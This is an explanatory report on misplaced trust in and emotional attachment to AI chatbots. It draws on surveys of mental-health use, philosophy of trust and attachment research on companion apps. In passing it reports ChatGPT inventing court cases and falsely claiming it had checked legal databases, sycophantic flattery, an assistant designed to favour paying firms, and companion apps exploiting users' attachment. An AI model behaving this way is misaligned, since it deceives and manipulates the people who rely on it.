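# Misplaced trust in AI chatbots used as friends, therapists and advisers

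## How people use chatbots for company, therapy and advice

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, turned chatbots into a mass product. By early 2026 at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, but also for comfort, help with depression, and advice about medicines, debts and marriages. Some develop misplaced trust, which means they trust a chatbot more than it deserves for the task, or credit it with a quality it lacks, such as loyalty or discretion.

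One hypothetical user talks every evening to a companion app, a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend or partner. She loves these conversations and would grieve if the company closed the app, but she believes little of what it tells her and looks up anything important elsewhere. A second hypothetical user feels nothing for the assistant he uses at work. He asks it whether he can halve his blood-pressure tablets because they make him dizzy, and he halves them after it confidently says yes.

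The man with the tablets trusts a chatbot too much, which is the problem this report covers. The woman is emotionally attached to one, which is a different state with different harms. She already knows that chatbots make mistakes, so a warning about that would not help her. He is not attached, so reducing attachment would not help his blood pressure. A person can be both attached and too trusting, though, because affection may make advice easier to believe.

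People rather like the woman do exist. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of the companion app Replika and held 30 interviews. Participants described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. (Denying that a program is a person is not quite the same as doubting its answers, so the match is only partial.)

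### How a chatbot produces an answer

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers start with a model whose billions of settings are random and run it over an enormous body of existing text. At each point, software compares the model's prediction with the real next fragment and adjusts the settings to make that fragment slightly more probable. To write an answer, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

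After this first stage, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering people. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. In the best-known method, people read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its replies higher. They also reward correct answers to problems that software can check, such as equations. Many chatbots now search the web before replying.

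People who rate chatbot replies can easily tell whether a reply is clear and kind, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a dose is safe for a stranger with kidney disease. They may also prefer replies that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree when that is not warranted. A chatbot's wrong answers are also as fluent as its right ones, because the same process produces both.

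*Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, a review of research on such apps, describes how these broadly trained systems can write, explain and brainstorm without specific training for each task. A chatbot will therefore attempt counselling as readily as it will write a cover letter. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting abilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. When a user sees a chatbot do one task well, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the chatbot will do the next one well.

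People confided in computer programs long before today's chatbots existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for keywords and rephrased it by fixed rules. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and might answer a statement about being unhappy with a question about the unhappiness. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. This is the first recorded case of a user treating a conversation with a program as private.

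### Assistants, companions and therapy programs

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about almost anything, while companion apps offer a relationship. A Replika user picks a name, an avatar and a role for the chatbot, such as friend or romantic partner, and the app keeps information from one conversation to the next. Manoli and colleagues report that Replika had more than 30 million users by August 2024.

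Purpose-built therapy programs aim for a clinical result, and researchers can test them like other treatments. One example is Kai, whose designers consulted licensed therapists and psychologists. The Jerusalem Post reported that researchers compared Kai with in-person group therapy and a waiting list among almost 1,000 distressed Israeli students.

The labels describe companies' products better than they describe how people use them. Manoli and colleagues found that some people use Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. They recruited only people who spent more than three hours a week with one of the two chatbots, so casual users may mix the roles less. Researchers also classify the products inconsistently. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, groups Replika with the therapy program Woebot among apps that companies market for mental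 health support.

Among young people who seek support from chatbots, 69% use all-purpose programs, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). Good results in a trial of a program like Kai, which clinicians helped to design, are therefore weak evidence about the programs that most of these young people use.

### How many people do this

Published estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary widely. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers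 from 24,132 pupils in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, and found that only 2.7% reported such use in the past year.

The gap is partly due to whom the percentage describes. The "nearly a third" is a share of AI users, 29.3% of 584 in Israel, according to Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew-language science magazine *Hayadan*. It excludes people who don't use AI, and how many of them there are is unclear, at least in the United States. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, reported that 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, in a poll by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Three months after Pew's fieldwork, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. If the Israeli rate held in America, which nobody has shown, about 14% to 19% of all adults would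 have sought support from AI. The American health-policy organisation KFF got 16% when it asked adults in early 2026.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. In most surveys, researchers ask people directly what they do with AI. The English pupils saw a list of places where a young person might get mental health support, from informational websites to specialist services, with AI platforms as one entry. A boy who had complained to ChatGPT about his friends might well mention this when asked about AI but not tick AI platforms on that list. Okechukwu and colleagues think their framing may have produced a more conservative estimate.

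That may not be the whole explanation. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used chatbots this way in the past year. The Fund reported that figure alongside one for online mental health support of any kind (53%), so its respondents were also thinking about support. Age differences can't fully explain the gap. Over half of the pupils in the English school survey were in the 11-to-14 stage, but even if every user had come from the older stages, the rate there would have been only about 6%. The surveys also covered different places. The schools were mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the researchers did not select them at random.

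Estimates also depend on what counts as mental health. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. The strict definition required an identifiable real person who explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The broad one required only that the topic come up, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many. In a check against human readers, a third of the conversations that the software flagged were not about mental health, but errors on that scale cannot explain a 23-fold difference.

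These figures are also shares of conversations, whereas surveys count people. Someone who has 99 conversations with a chatbot about chores and one for emotional support counts in a survey as a person who uses it for support, but only 1% of their conversations are of that kind. A low share of conversations and a high share of people can therefore both be right.

Estimates also depend on who responds to the survey. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed estimates ranging from 3% to 70%. The five polls that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while fourteen online polls without a stated check averaged 35.8%. The review cites research suggesting that bots may supply 30–50% of the responses to such surveys. Its own estimate, 27% of AI users, combines both kinds of poll and mixes samples of AI users with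 samples of whole populations. That figure is a rough midpoint and probably high.

Even when survey respondents are real, they choose whether to take part. A quarter of the 2,020 students who answered one survey had used generative AI for help with their mental health in the previous six months, according to the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026). Waterman (2026) notes in *One in four students use AI for mental health support* that these respondents were only 9.1% of the students. Students with something to report may have been more likely to reply. The same caution applies to *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll by the charity Mental Health UK in which 64% of people aged 25 to 34 had used chatbots this way.

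The estimates differ partly because use has grown. In early 2024, 5% of 428 American students had sought mental health support from a chatbot, although 49% had used one for some purpose (Rackoff, Zhang and Newman, 2025, *Chatbot-delivered mental health support*). Among Americans aged 12 to 21, the share who had sought such support rose from 13.1% in February and March 2025 to 19.2% that November, according to two surveys by one research team. The 2.7% figure for English pupils is already old, since they were surveyed between February and May 2025.

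In all these surveys, despite their different methods, people in distress used chatbots for support more than others did. In the Israeli sample, the rate was 47% among those who reported severe distress. At Bath, it was over a third among students with very low wellbeing. In England, pupils who often felt lonely had about 1.6 times the odds of use of comparable pupils who did not, and use was also more likely among those with more symptoms of depression and anxiety or a history of self-harm. Each survey collected data at a single point in time, so the results cannot show whether chatbot use worsens distress, relieves it or merely follows it. But the higher rates of use mean that errors in this kind of support would disproportionately affect people who are already unwell.

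*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the report of the November 2025 survey, found that 63.3% of users had told nobody they used chatbots for mental health, which leaves no one else in a position to notice bad advice. They may still have had other help, since 92.1% of the English users also had support from another source.

Among American users, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, while 55.9% of English users called it helpful. But only the English pupils could answer "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and 31.4% did. The shares who found the advice unhelpful were closer, at 8.3% of American users and 12.8% of English users. Researchers in neither country checked whether the advice was good.

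### What Americans think of it

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots mostly help or mostly hurt people who use them for support. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 39% thought chatbots mostly hurt people who turn to them out of loneliness, and 19% thought they mostly help. For depression, 36% thought they mostly hurt and 17% thought they mostly help. For stress, the figures were 29% and 22%. Depending on the problem, between 27% and 33% were not sure, and 14% to 18% saw neither help nor harm.

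Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, but they are also the most pessimistic about chatbots' effect on loneliness, with 49% saying they do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to help. At least four in ten people aged 65 and over are unsure on every survey item. Asian Americans are the only ethnic group in which more people say chatbots help with loneliness (37%) than hurt (25%), though Pew interviewed them only in English.

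The question was about other people, and those who use chatbots themselves describe their experience differently. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health information find it helpful. Some of these users make their own diagnoses with a chatbot's help. Rainie and Anderson found that many users thought chatbots had given them better advice than family or friends might have, but 39% felt they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers and 22% had felt manipulated.

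Many people do not use chatbots at all. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 76% of these non-users gave doubt about getting accurate information as a reason, Gizmodo reported. That doubt is justified for some questions, but for others it keeps them from getting a correct answer.

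## What trust is, and whether a chatbot can be trusted

When Americans avoid chatbots because they doubt the answers, they are choosing not to rely on them. Many philosophers would say that nobody could trust a chatbot, however accurate it became, because trust is more than reliance.

An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, uses a bed of prize tulips to illustrate the difference between relying on something and trusting someone. If the tulips' owner goes on holiday and the automatic sprinkler she relied on to water them fails, she will be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. If she had instead trusted her neighbour Roxy to water them, and Roxy had carelessly let them die, she might rightly feel betrayed.

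To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, or that the information it gives is right, regardless of how one feels about it. Reliance does not require certainty. A sprinkler's owner may suspect that it is faulty and still rely on it when she leaves for the airport, because she has no better option. Trust is harder to define. Most philosophers treat it as reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's words (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*), but they disagree about what that factor is.

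### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the article that shaped the modern debate, that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. People can rely on someone's habits, fear or greed without trusting them. People who trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant, for example, kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his routine had nothing to do with them.

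Baier also noticed that trust gives the other person some discretion. Roxy has to decide whether the tulips need water after rain. If she digs them up and plants roses, she has exceeded what her neighbour entrusted to her, even if she meant well. A sprinkler on a timer has no such discretion. A chatbot is a less simple case, because the user does not control which facts about tulips its answer includes or omits.

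Richard Holton argued that a person who trusts Roxy takes a "participant stance" towards her, treating her as someone to thank, blame and hold responsible. The person is ready to feel grateful if Roxy remembers the tulips and betrayed if she forgets. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that philosophers who treat betrayal as the mark of trust have overlooked Baier's words "or at least let down". A goalkeeper whose defender misses the ball feels let down, but hardly betrayed. Betrayal, on this view, requires a relationship that depends on loyalty, such as a monogamous couple's. If that is right, a user is more likely to feel betrayed in a "romance" with a companion app than by a chatbot's bad gardening advice.

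In 1996, Karen Jones defined trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Roxy, for example, waters the tulips partly because she knows her neighbour depends on her. Jones later dropped goodwill from her definition. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the definition excludes too many cases, because people trust strangers and doctors who feel nothing special for them. She decided that if goodwill means any positive motive at all, it explains very little.

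On Hawley's account, to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and to rely on them to meet it. Her example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, is a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets her eat the leftovers. She relies on the leftovers, but she has no grounds for complaint if there are none one day, unless the two had arranged to eat together. Motives don't matter on this account, so even if Roxy privately dislikes her neighbour, the neighbour can trust her to water the tulips because she said she would. Of these accounts, Hawley's fits professional advice best, since people often trust a pharmacist they have never met.

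### The argument that nobody can trust a chatbot

These theories have led some philosophers to conclude that trust in AI is a category error. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report from Google DeepMind, describes their position. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs:

1. Trust requires a party that can have goodwill towards the person who trusts, or can make a commitment to them.
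2. A chatbot can do neither.
3. So talk of trusting a chatbot is a mistake. People can only rely on one.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Chatbots readily produce sentences such as "I care about you" and "I promise", but these count against the claim that a chatbot can have neither goodwill nor commitments only if the chatbot means them. Roxy's promise binds her because she understands it and her neighbour can hold her to it. A chatbot may write that it will send a reminder on Tuesday when it has no way to send one.

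Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots cannot be sincere, because sincerity depends on how a speaker's words relate to their beliefs and chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. He concedes that this depends partly on what belief is, which he does not try to settle, and he places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks chatbots have the relevant kind of sincerity.

Jones's wording leaves some room for doubt. She held that people can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", and she counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. If a firm can have a will without feelings of its own, a chatbot's lack of feelings doesn't show that it has no will. But a firm contains people who can decide to honour a commitment and can answer for it if they don't, and a chatbot on its own has nothing comparable. The premise is probably true of present chatbots,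 and it is easier to defend when it is about commitments rather than goodwill, a word that philosophers have struggled to define.

### Trusting a rope

The other premise, that trust requires goodwill or commitment, is more doubtful. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) that people can also trust objects. He compares two rock climbers. The novice tests the rope gingerly and keeps telling herself that it will hold. She relies on it to save her life but does not yet trust it. The experienced climber gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the climb. The novice may know just as well that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she still lacks the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen calls trust.

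Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P, and also to deflect questions about whether to accept it. Trust comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome it. For example, a climber who finds a cut in her rope will start to question it again. By this definition, the owner of the tulips trusts her sprinkler if she never thinks about it while she is on the beach. She does not trust Roxy if she phones every evening to check.

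Nguyen defends the idea that a rope can betray someone by pointing out that people do speak this way about things, and not only as a joke. Earthquake survivors have written of being betrayed by the ground, and people with failing memories say something similar. He thinks we build some things into our own thinking and movement, and react sharply when they stop working as part of us. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, because we never built it in. He admits that other philosophers of trust find this way of speaking bizarre, and he does not want to replace their theories. He thinks there are at least two kinds of trust, and that people often have both towards the same person.

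Several other philosophers reject a single strict definition. Jonathan Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t* (2019), argues that people do trust inanimate objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a basic stance that comes before justified belief and extends to objects and to our own senses. Paul Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, distinguishes two kinds of trust. "Predictive" trust is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out well. A skater can trust ice in this way, and if it cracks she may be disappointed but not betrayed. In "affective" trust, we expect someone to do what we are relying on them to do because they ought to. Unlike nearly everyone else, Joshua Kelsall argues that trust is not a form of reliance, partly because reliance cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal. Because philosophers disagree so much about what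 "trust" means, we cannot use the word's meaning to determine what people are doing when they believe a chatbot.

A chatbot user can agree that chatbots make mistakes and still never question the answer on the screen. Nguyen's version of trust describes this common pattern especially well. He imagines a scientist, Esi, who studies how unreliable memory is and readily applies her findings to herself. Yet she doesn't question her memory of breakfast. In Nguyen's sense she trusts her memory, because her doubts are general and she doesn't apply them to that particular memory.

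Nguyen does not recommend this attitude towards everything. He calls people technologically gullible when they build new tools into their lives too quickly, and he warns that a service such as Google Search can change how it works without its users knowing. A rope changes only as it wears, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight while the user, out of habit, still doesn't question it.

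### Trusting the company instead

Some philosophers would say that people who trust a chatbot are really trusting the company behind it. According to Nguyen, Sanford Goldberg thinks that when a telephone fails, its owner really feels betrayed by the people who made it. The owner of the dead tulips might write an angry letter to the sprinkler's manufacturer, especially if it had guaranteed the valve. Even a philosopher who is strict about trust can accept this, because companies make commitments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* likewise allows that people can trust an AI system in a "derived" sense, by trusting those who built or tested it.

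Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, and she cannot learn that from the maker's good intentions. Nguyen also points out that the makers of machine-learning systems do not fully understand what they have made. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, develops a similar point. With most instruments, some expert understands how they work and can vouch for the readings. An expert can say whether a particular chatbot answer is right, or when errors are likely, but no expert can yet vouch for everything a chatbot writes.

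Companies do not offer the guarantee either. The Conversation quotes a notice from OpenAI's website that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times". A user may reasonably trust a company to keep a privacy promise it has made. But a user who believes an answer about tulips because a large company made the chatbot is relying on a commitment the company has declined to make. Trust in the company therefore explains only part of the trust people place in chatbots.

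### Believing what a chatbot writes

Suppose the owner asks both Roxy and a chatbot how often to water tulips, and each gives the same answer. On the assurance view of testimony, Roxy has also taken responsibility for the truth of her answer, and this guarantee is itself a reason to believe her. Her neighbour could feel let down on learning that she had guessed, even if the guess was right. The Conversation argues that ChatGPT cannot take responsibility for its statements, so it offers no guarantee and cannot lie, even when a statement is false.

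Not everyone accepts the assurance view. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason for doubt. Neither theory requires her to trust the speaker, so both may seem to make believing a chatbot easier to justify. Heersmink and colleagues show that a user who mistakes a chatbot's output for testimony risks being misled under either theory. If intelligible statements deserve belief by default, so do a chatbot's intelligible errors. Requiring positive reasons may not protect her either, because the chatbot's smooth and confident prose can look like one.

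The user might instead judge the answer as she would judge a claim on an unfamiliar web page. Magnus examines five ways people do this and argues that chatbots undermine all five, though not equally. One way is to go by authority, as when people believe a botanical garden over an anonymous post. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models what people say and not the world they are talking about. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

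People also judge an answer by its style, since someone who writes like a botanist has usually learned some botany, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Checking whether the content is plausible helps a little more. It can rule out an absurd answer, but it is only weak evidence for a reasonable-sounding one, because a chatbot may word a guess the same way as a fact.

A more careful user might test a source on what she already knows and, if it passes, believe it on the rest. This works fairly well with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where hers did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could describe a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science quite well, then go badly wrong about an obscure thesis closely related to it. The last method he considers is comparing several sources. He thinks asking several chatbots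 is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway has little need of the chatbot.

Parts of this case are out of date, since Magnus tested ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. When a chatbot links to a web page, the user can judge that page as they would any other. Post-training also partly rewards correct answers, so the whole process is no longer indifferent to truth. The argument about authority was open to question from the start. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but people are right to believe a good one because someone has measured its accuracy.

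Magnus argues more convincingly that a chatbot's accuracy depends on the version, the topic and the wording of the question, so no single figure describes it. Users need what researchers call calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the chatbot's reliability for the task at hand. A general impression of a chatbot is a poor guide to its reliability on a particular task.

### Competence, aims and feelings

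People trust a chatbot for more than its accuracy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* separates competence trust, that an assistant is able to do the job, from alignment trust, that the assistant or its developer has the right aims towards the user. Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot to recommend a fertiliser for her tulips. She may be confident that it can identify a good one without knowing whether its recommendation serves her or a manufacturer that has paid for it.

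The DeepMind report gives a similar example, in which a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit him, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The assistant is competent, so testing whether it can book a flight would not reveal the problem. The report contrasts developers with doctors, who work under long-established professional standards and whose goals are largely the same as their patients'. Developers usually want satisfied users, but they also have other goals, and users can seldom see what a system is designed to favour.

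The two kinds of trust may also lead to different mistakes. According to *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), research on human teamwork suggests that people accept a partner's work mainly because they think the partner is competent, but are more willing to share information if they think the partner is benevolent and honest. If this carries over to chatbots, too much competence trust would lead people to follow bad advice, and too much alignment trust would lead them to share things they should have kept private. The DeepMind report gives the same warning about disclosure.

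Psychologists draw a different distinction, based on the reasons for trust. Cognitive trust comes from judging, on the evidence, that someone is competent and dependable, while emotional trust comes from ties that make a person feel comfortable relying on someone. The owner might trust Roxy because the tulips survived last summer, or because Roxy is warm and has always been kind to her. Emotional trust differs from emotional attachment, since a person can feel safe with a neighbour without needing her, although some philosophers tie trust and attachment more closely together.

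Alignment trust can be cognitive as well as emotional. A man who asks a chatbot about his symptoms may infer that it is committed to his health, because doctors are. His trust concerns the chatbot's aims, but he reached it by reasoning from a poor analogy. Another user may reach the same trust through months of friendly conversation. The DeepMind report notes that people can form emotional bonds with a system, and trust it because of them, while knowing that it is a machine.

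Researchers often measure cognitive trust in AI by whether people accept its advice and act on it. In the philosophers' terms, this measures reliance. Such an experiment would count someone as trusting a chatbot even if she followed its directions because she was lost and had no other guidance.

### A working definition

Trust in chatbots is most usefully defined broadly, as an attitude of willing dependence on another's competence or goodwill. Because trust is an attitude, someone can rely on a chatbot reluctantly without trusting it, or trust it while not using it. The definition covers both users who think a chatbot is accurate and users who think it cares about them.

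The DeepMind report, which also uses a broad definition of trust, acknowledges that this risks making software sound human. But a strict definition has the worse drawback of excluding people whose trust exposes them to harm. If a woman tells a companion app her secrets because she is sure it would never betray her, it would be strange to say that she does not trust it.

Misplaced trust in chatbots is possible even if the strict philosophers are right about them. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust, so a person can trust something that isn't trustworthy. On Hawley's account, trusting someone involves believing that they have a commitment, and a user can wrongly believe this of a chatbot. The strict view then implies that this kind of trust in a chatbot is always misplaced, not that nobody has it. A philosopher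 may prefer not to call the attitude trust, but the user is still mistaken.

The man who halved his blood-pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice overestimated its competence if he took the answer to be accurate. If he also assumed that the chatbot was looking out for him, as his doctor would, he was relying on a commitment that nobody had made.

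## What emotional attachment is and how it differs from trust

The woman who talks to her companion app every evening would grieve if its maker shut it down, even though she makes neither of these mistakes. Philosophers and psychologists would say she is attached to the app, and they describe attachment quite differently from trust.

### Needing one particular thing

Blake, an invented two-year-old in Wonderly's *On Being Attached* (2016), takes a fluffy red blanket almost everywhere and clutches it when he is frightened. On his first day of pre-school, he stood in a corner and would not join the other children until his mother fetched the blanket from the car. She once offered him a nearly identical one, and he refused it.

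The philosopher Monique Wonderly finds three features in cases like Blake's. The attached person has a lasting desire to engage with one particular person or thing and accepts no substitute. Long separation, or even the prospect of it, makes her feel less secure, and contact makes her feel more secure. Wonderly uses "security" to mean a confidence that one is all right and can cope with the world, which is broader than safety. An adult who loses it may therefore feel "off-kilter" rather than frightened. People can also be attached to activities. Another of Wonderly's characters, Riley, needs his morning run, and no other exercise will settle him.

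Wonderly calls this a felt need because the person may be wrong about needing the thing. A wife may be attached to an abusive husband and feel worse when he is away, even though she would be better off without him. A user's attachment to a chatbot is therefore no evidence that the chatbot is good for the user.

Attachment also differs from caring. On Wonderly's account, we care about people for their sake but are attached to them for our own. For example, Olivia becomes depressed when she doesn't see her colleague Tim, and she sabotages his application to a distant college to keep him nearby. She is attached to Tim but does not care about him. Riley cares a great deal about his sister but is not attached to her, since they seldom speak and this does not make him feel less secure. A user can likewise need a chatbot without caring how it fares, and many would say that a chatbot cannot fare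 well or badly.

### Four marks of attachment in chatbot users

The British psychologist John Bowlby and his colleague Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers. An attached infant tries to stay close to her main carer, turns to the carer as a safe haven when frightened, uses the carer as a secure base from which to explore an unfamiliar room, and protests when the carer leaves. Psychologists later applied these four signs to adult couples, but few have applied them to objects.

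De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four marks, but the evidence he collects is much better for some than for others.

People who use companion chatbots seek closeness. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, and some kept it open while they worked. Ratings of closeness are better evidence than daily use, since people also check the weather every day. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their close friends or anyone else except a family member. When researchers asked ChatGPT users similar questions, they ranked it below every human relationship on the list.

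Some of the evidence of distress at separation comes from a change to the Replika app. In 2023 its maker tightened age checks and removed a paid feature for sexual roleplay worldwide, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. The later posts expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and talked more about having lost the companion altogether.

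Customers also complain when a company spoils a product, so the researchers tried to separate mourning from disappointment. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a favourite app, a brand, a voice assistant, a game character, a car or a pet. Users expected to mourn the companion more than anything else on the list except the pet, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss. People often misjudge how they will feel, but the Reddit posts, written after a real loss, also suggest mourning.

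Users also get comfort from companions. In experiments, talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a different experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. But these experiments don't show that people use companions as a safe haven, which is where someone goes when upset, because the researchers assigned participants to use the chatbot. In a more relevant survey of American teenagers, 12% said they used companions for emotional or mental health support.

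De Freitas concedes that his case is weakest for the secure base, which would let a user go out into the world more confidently because the chatbot was there to come back to. He cites a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. He also notes that 18% of the surveyed teenagers practised social interaction with companions. Both findings suggest that some benefit carries over into the rest of life, but they don't show that felt security produced it. Practising a conversation with a chatbot could help a shy teenager who feels nothing for it.

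De Freitas also calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning that they provoke unusually strong attachment. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features, such as replying, seeming to empathise and never passing judgement, and only the companions have all seven. Companions can also seem to need looking after, which some apps exploit to keep users from leaving. The claim holds up well when companions are compared with other technology, but not when they are compared with living things, since users felt closer to family than to their companion and expected to mourn a pet more. His list also omits permanence, which companions lack.

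### Habit, dependence and bonds with celebrities

Frequent use can look like attachment when it is only habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They paid the participants and checked screenshots to confirm that they had done it. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of the word-game group (26 people) said they were still playing regularly, while 22% of the Replika group (six people) said they were still chatting.

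Guingrich and Graziano found no evidence that companions are more addictive than word games. That is a fair conclusion about habit, but it does not show that people become more attached to Wordle than to Replika, because someone who plays Wordle over breakfast may be content with a different puzzle. The researchers measured who continued and for how long, but did not take the chatbot away to see who minded. Attachment can also exist with very little habit. For example, a user might open her companion app only after nightmares and still struggle without it.

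The trial shows that most people can stop using Replika after three weeks of daily contact. But its participants were randomly assigned to Replika, whereas ordinary users seek out a companion, often because they want company. The six who kept using it may have been attached to it, or they may simply have enjoyed it.

Emotional dependence is also different from attachment. A dependent person cannot easily cope without the thing they depend on, whereas attachment often helps people cope. In another of Wonderly's cases, Leslie calls her husband of 30 years her "rock" and feels more capable when he is near. An attached user might miss her chatbot for a week and still go to work, while a dependent user might not manage to. Dependence can also develop from habit, without affection. For example, a man might no longer be able to write to his sister without asking ChatGPT for the words.

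In a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, participants who were encouraged to chat socially and emotionally with an AI for ten minutes a day grew more attached to it but not significantly more dependent on it. In Fang and colleagues' four-week study of 981 people, those who spent longer with ChatGPT reported slightly more emotional dependence. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so dependence may have led to the longer conversations.

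Attachment to a chatbot partly resembles a fan's bond with a singer or television presenter, which psychologists call parasocial because only one party knows the other. Fans can grieve deeply when a celebrity dies, so people can be attached to someone who does not return the attachment. But a presenter has never heard the fan's secrets and says the same thing to every viewer, while a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written. A chatbot user may have to decide every evening whether to follow advice about her own marriage, a decision a fan seldom faces with a presenter.

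### A test for telling them apart

Emotional attachment to a chatbot shows in how a user reacts to losing access to it. Trust shows in whether the user acts on its advice, and whether they check it first. A user can be attached to a chatbot, trust it, both, or neither.

| State | Example | When the chatbot disappears | When it gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached and trusting | A widower who talks to a chatbot every night and lets it plan his savings | He grieves | He follows it unchecked |
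| Attached, not trusting | The woman with the companion app | She grieves | She looks it up elsewhere |
| Trusting, not attached | The man with the blood-pressure tablets | He switches to another chatbot | He follows it unchecked |
| Neither | A translator who uses a chatbot for rough drafts | She switches to another chatbot | She checks it against the original |

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) argue that people can know a companion is engineered and still engage with it as a companion. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, they gave 22 adults a chatbot companion called Day for a month, then told them about the goals and strategies that the researchers had built into its conversations. Some participants felt empowered by knowing, while others became disenchanted. The researchers' view fits the case of the woman, who needed a companion she did not believe, although enjoying a companion for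 a month is not the same as needing it.

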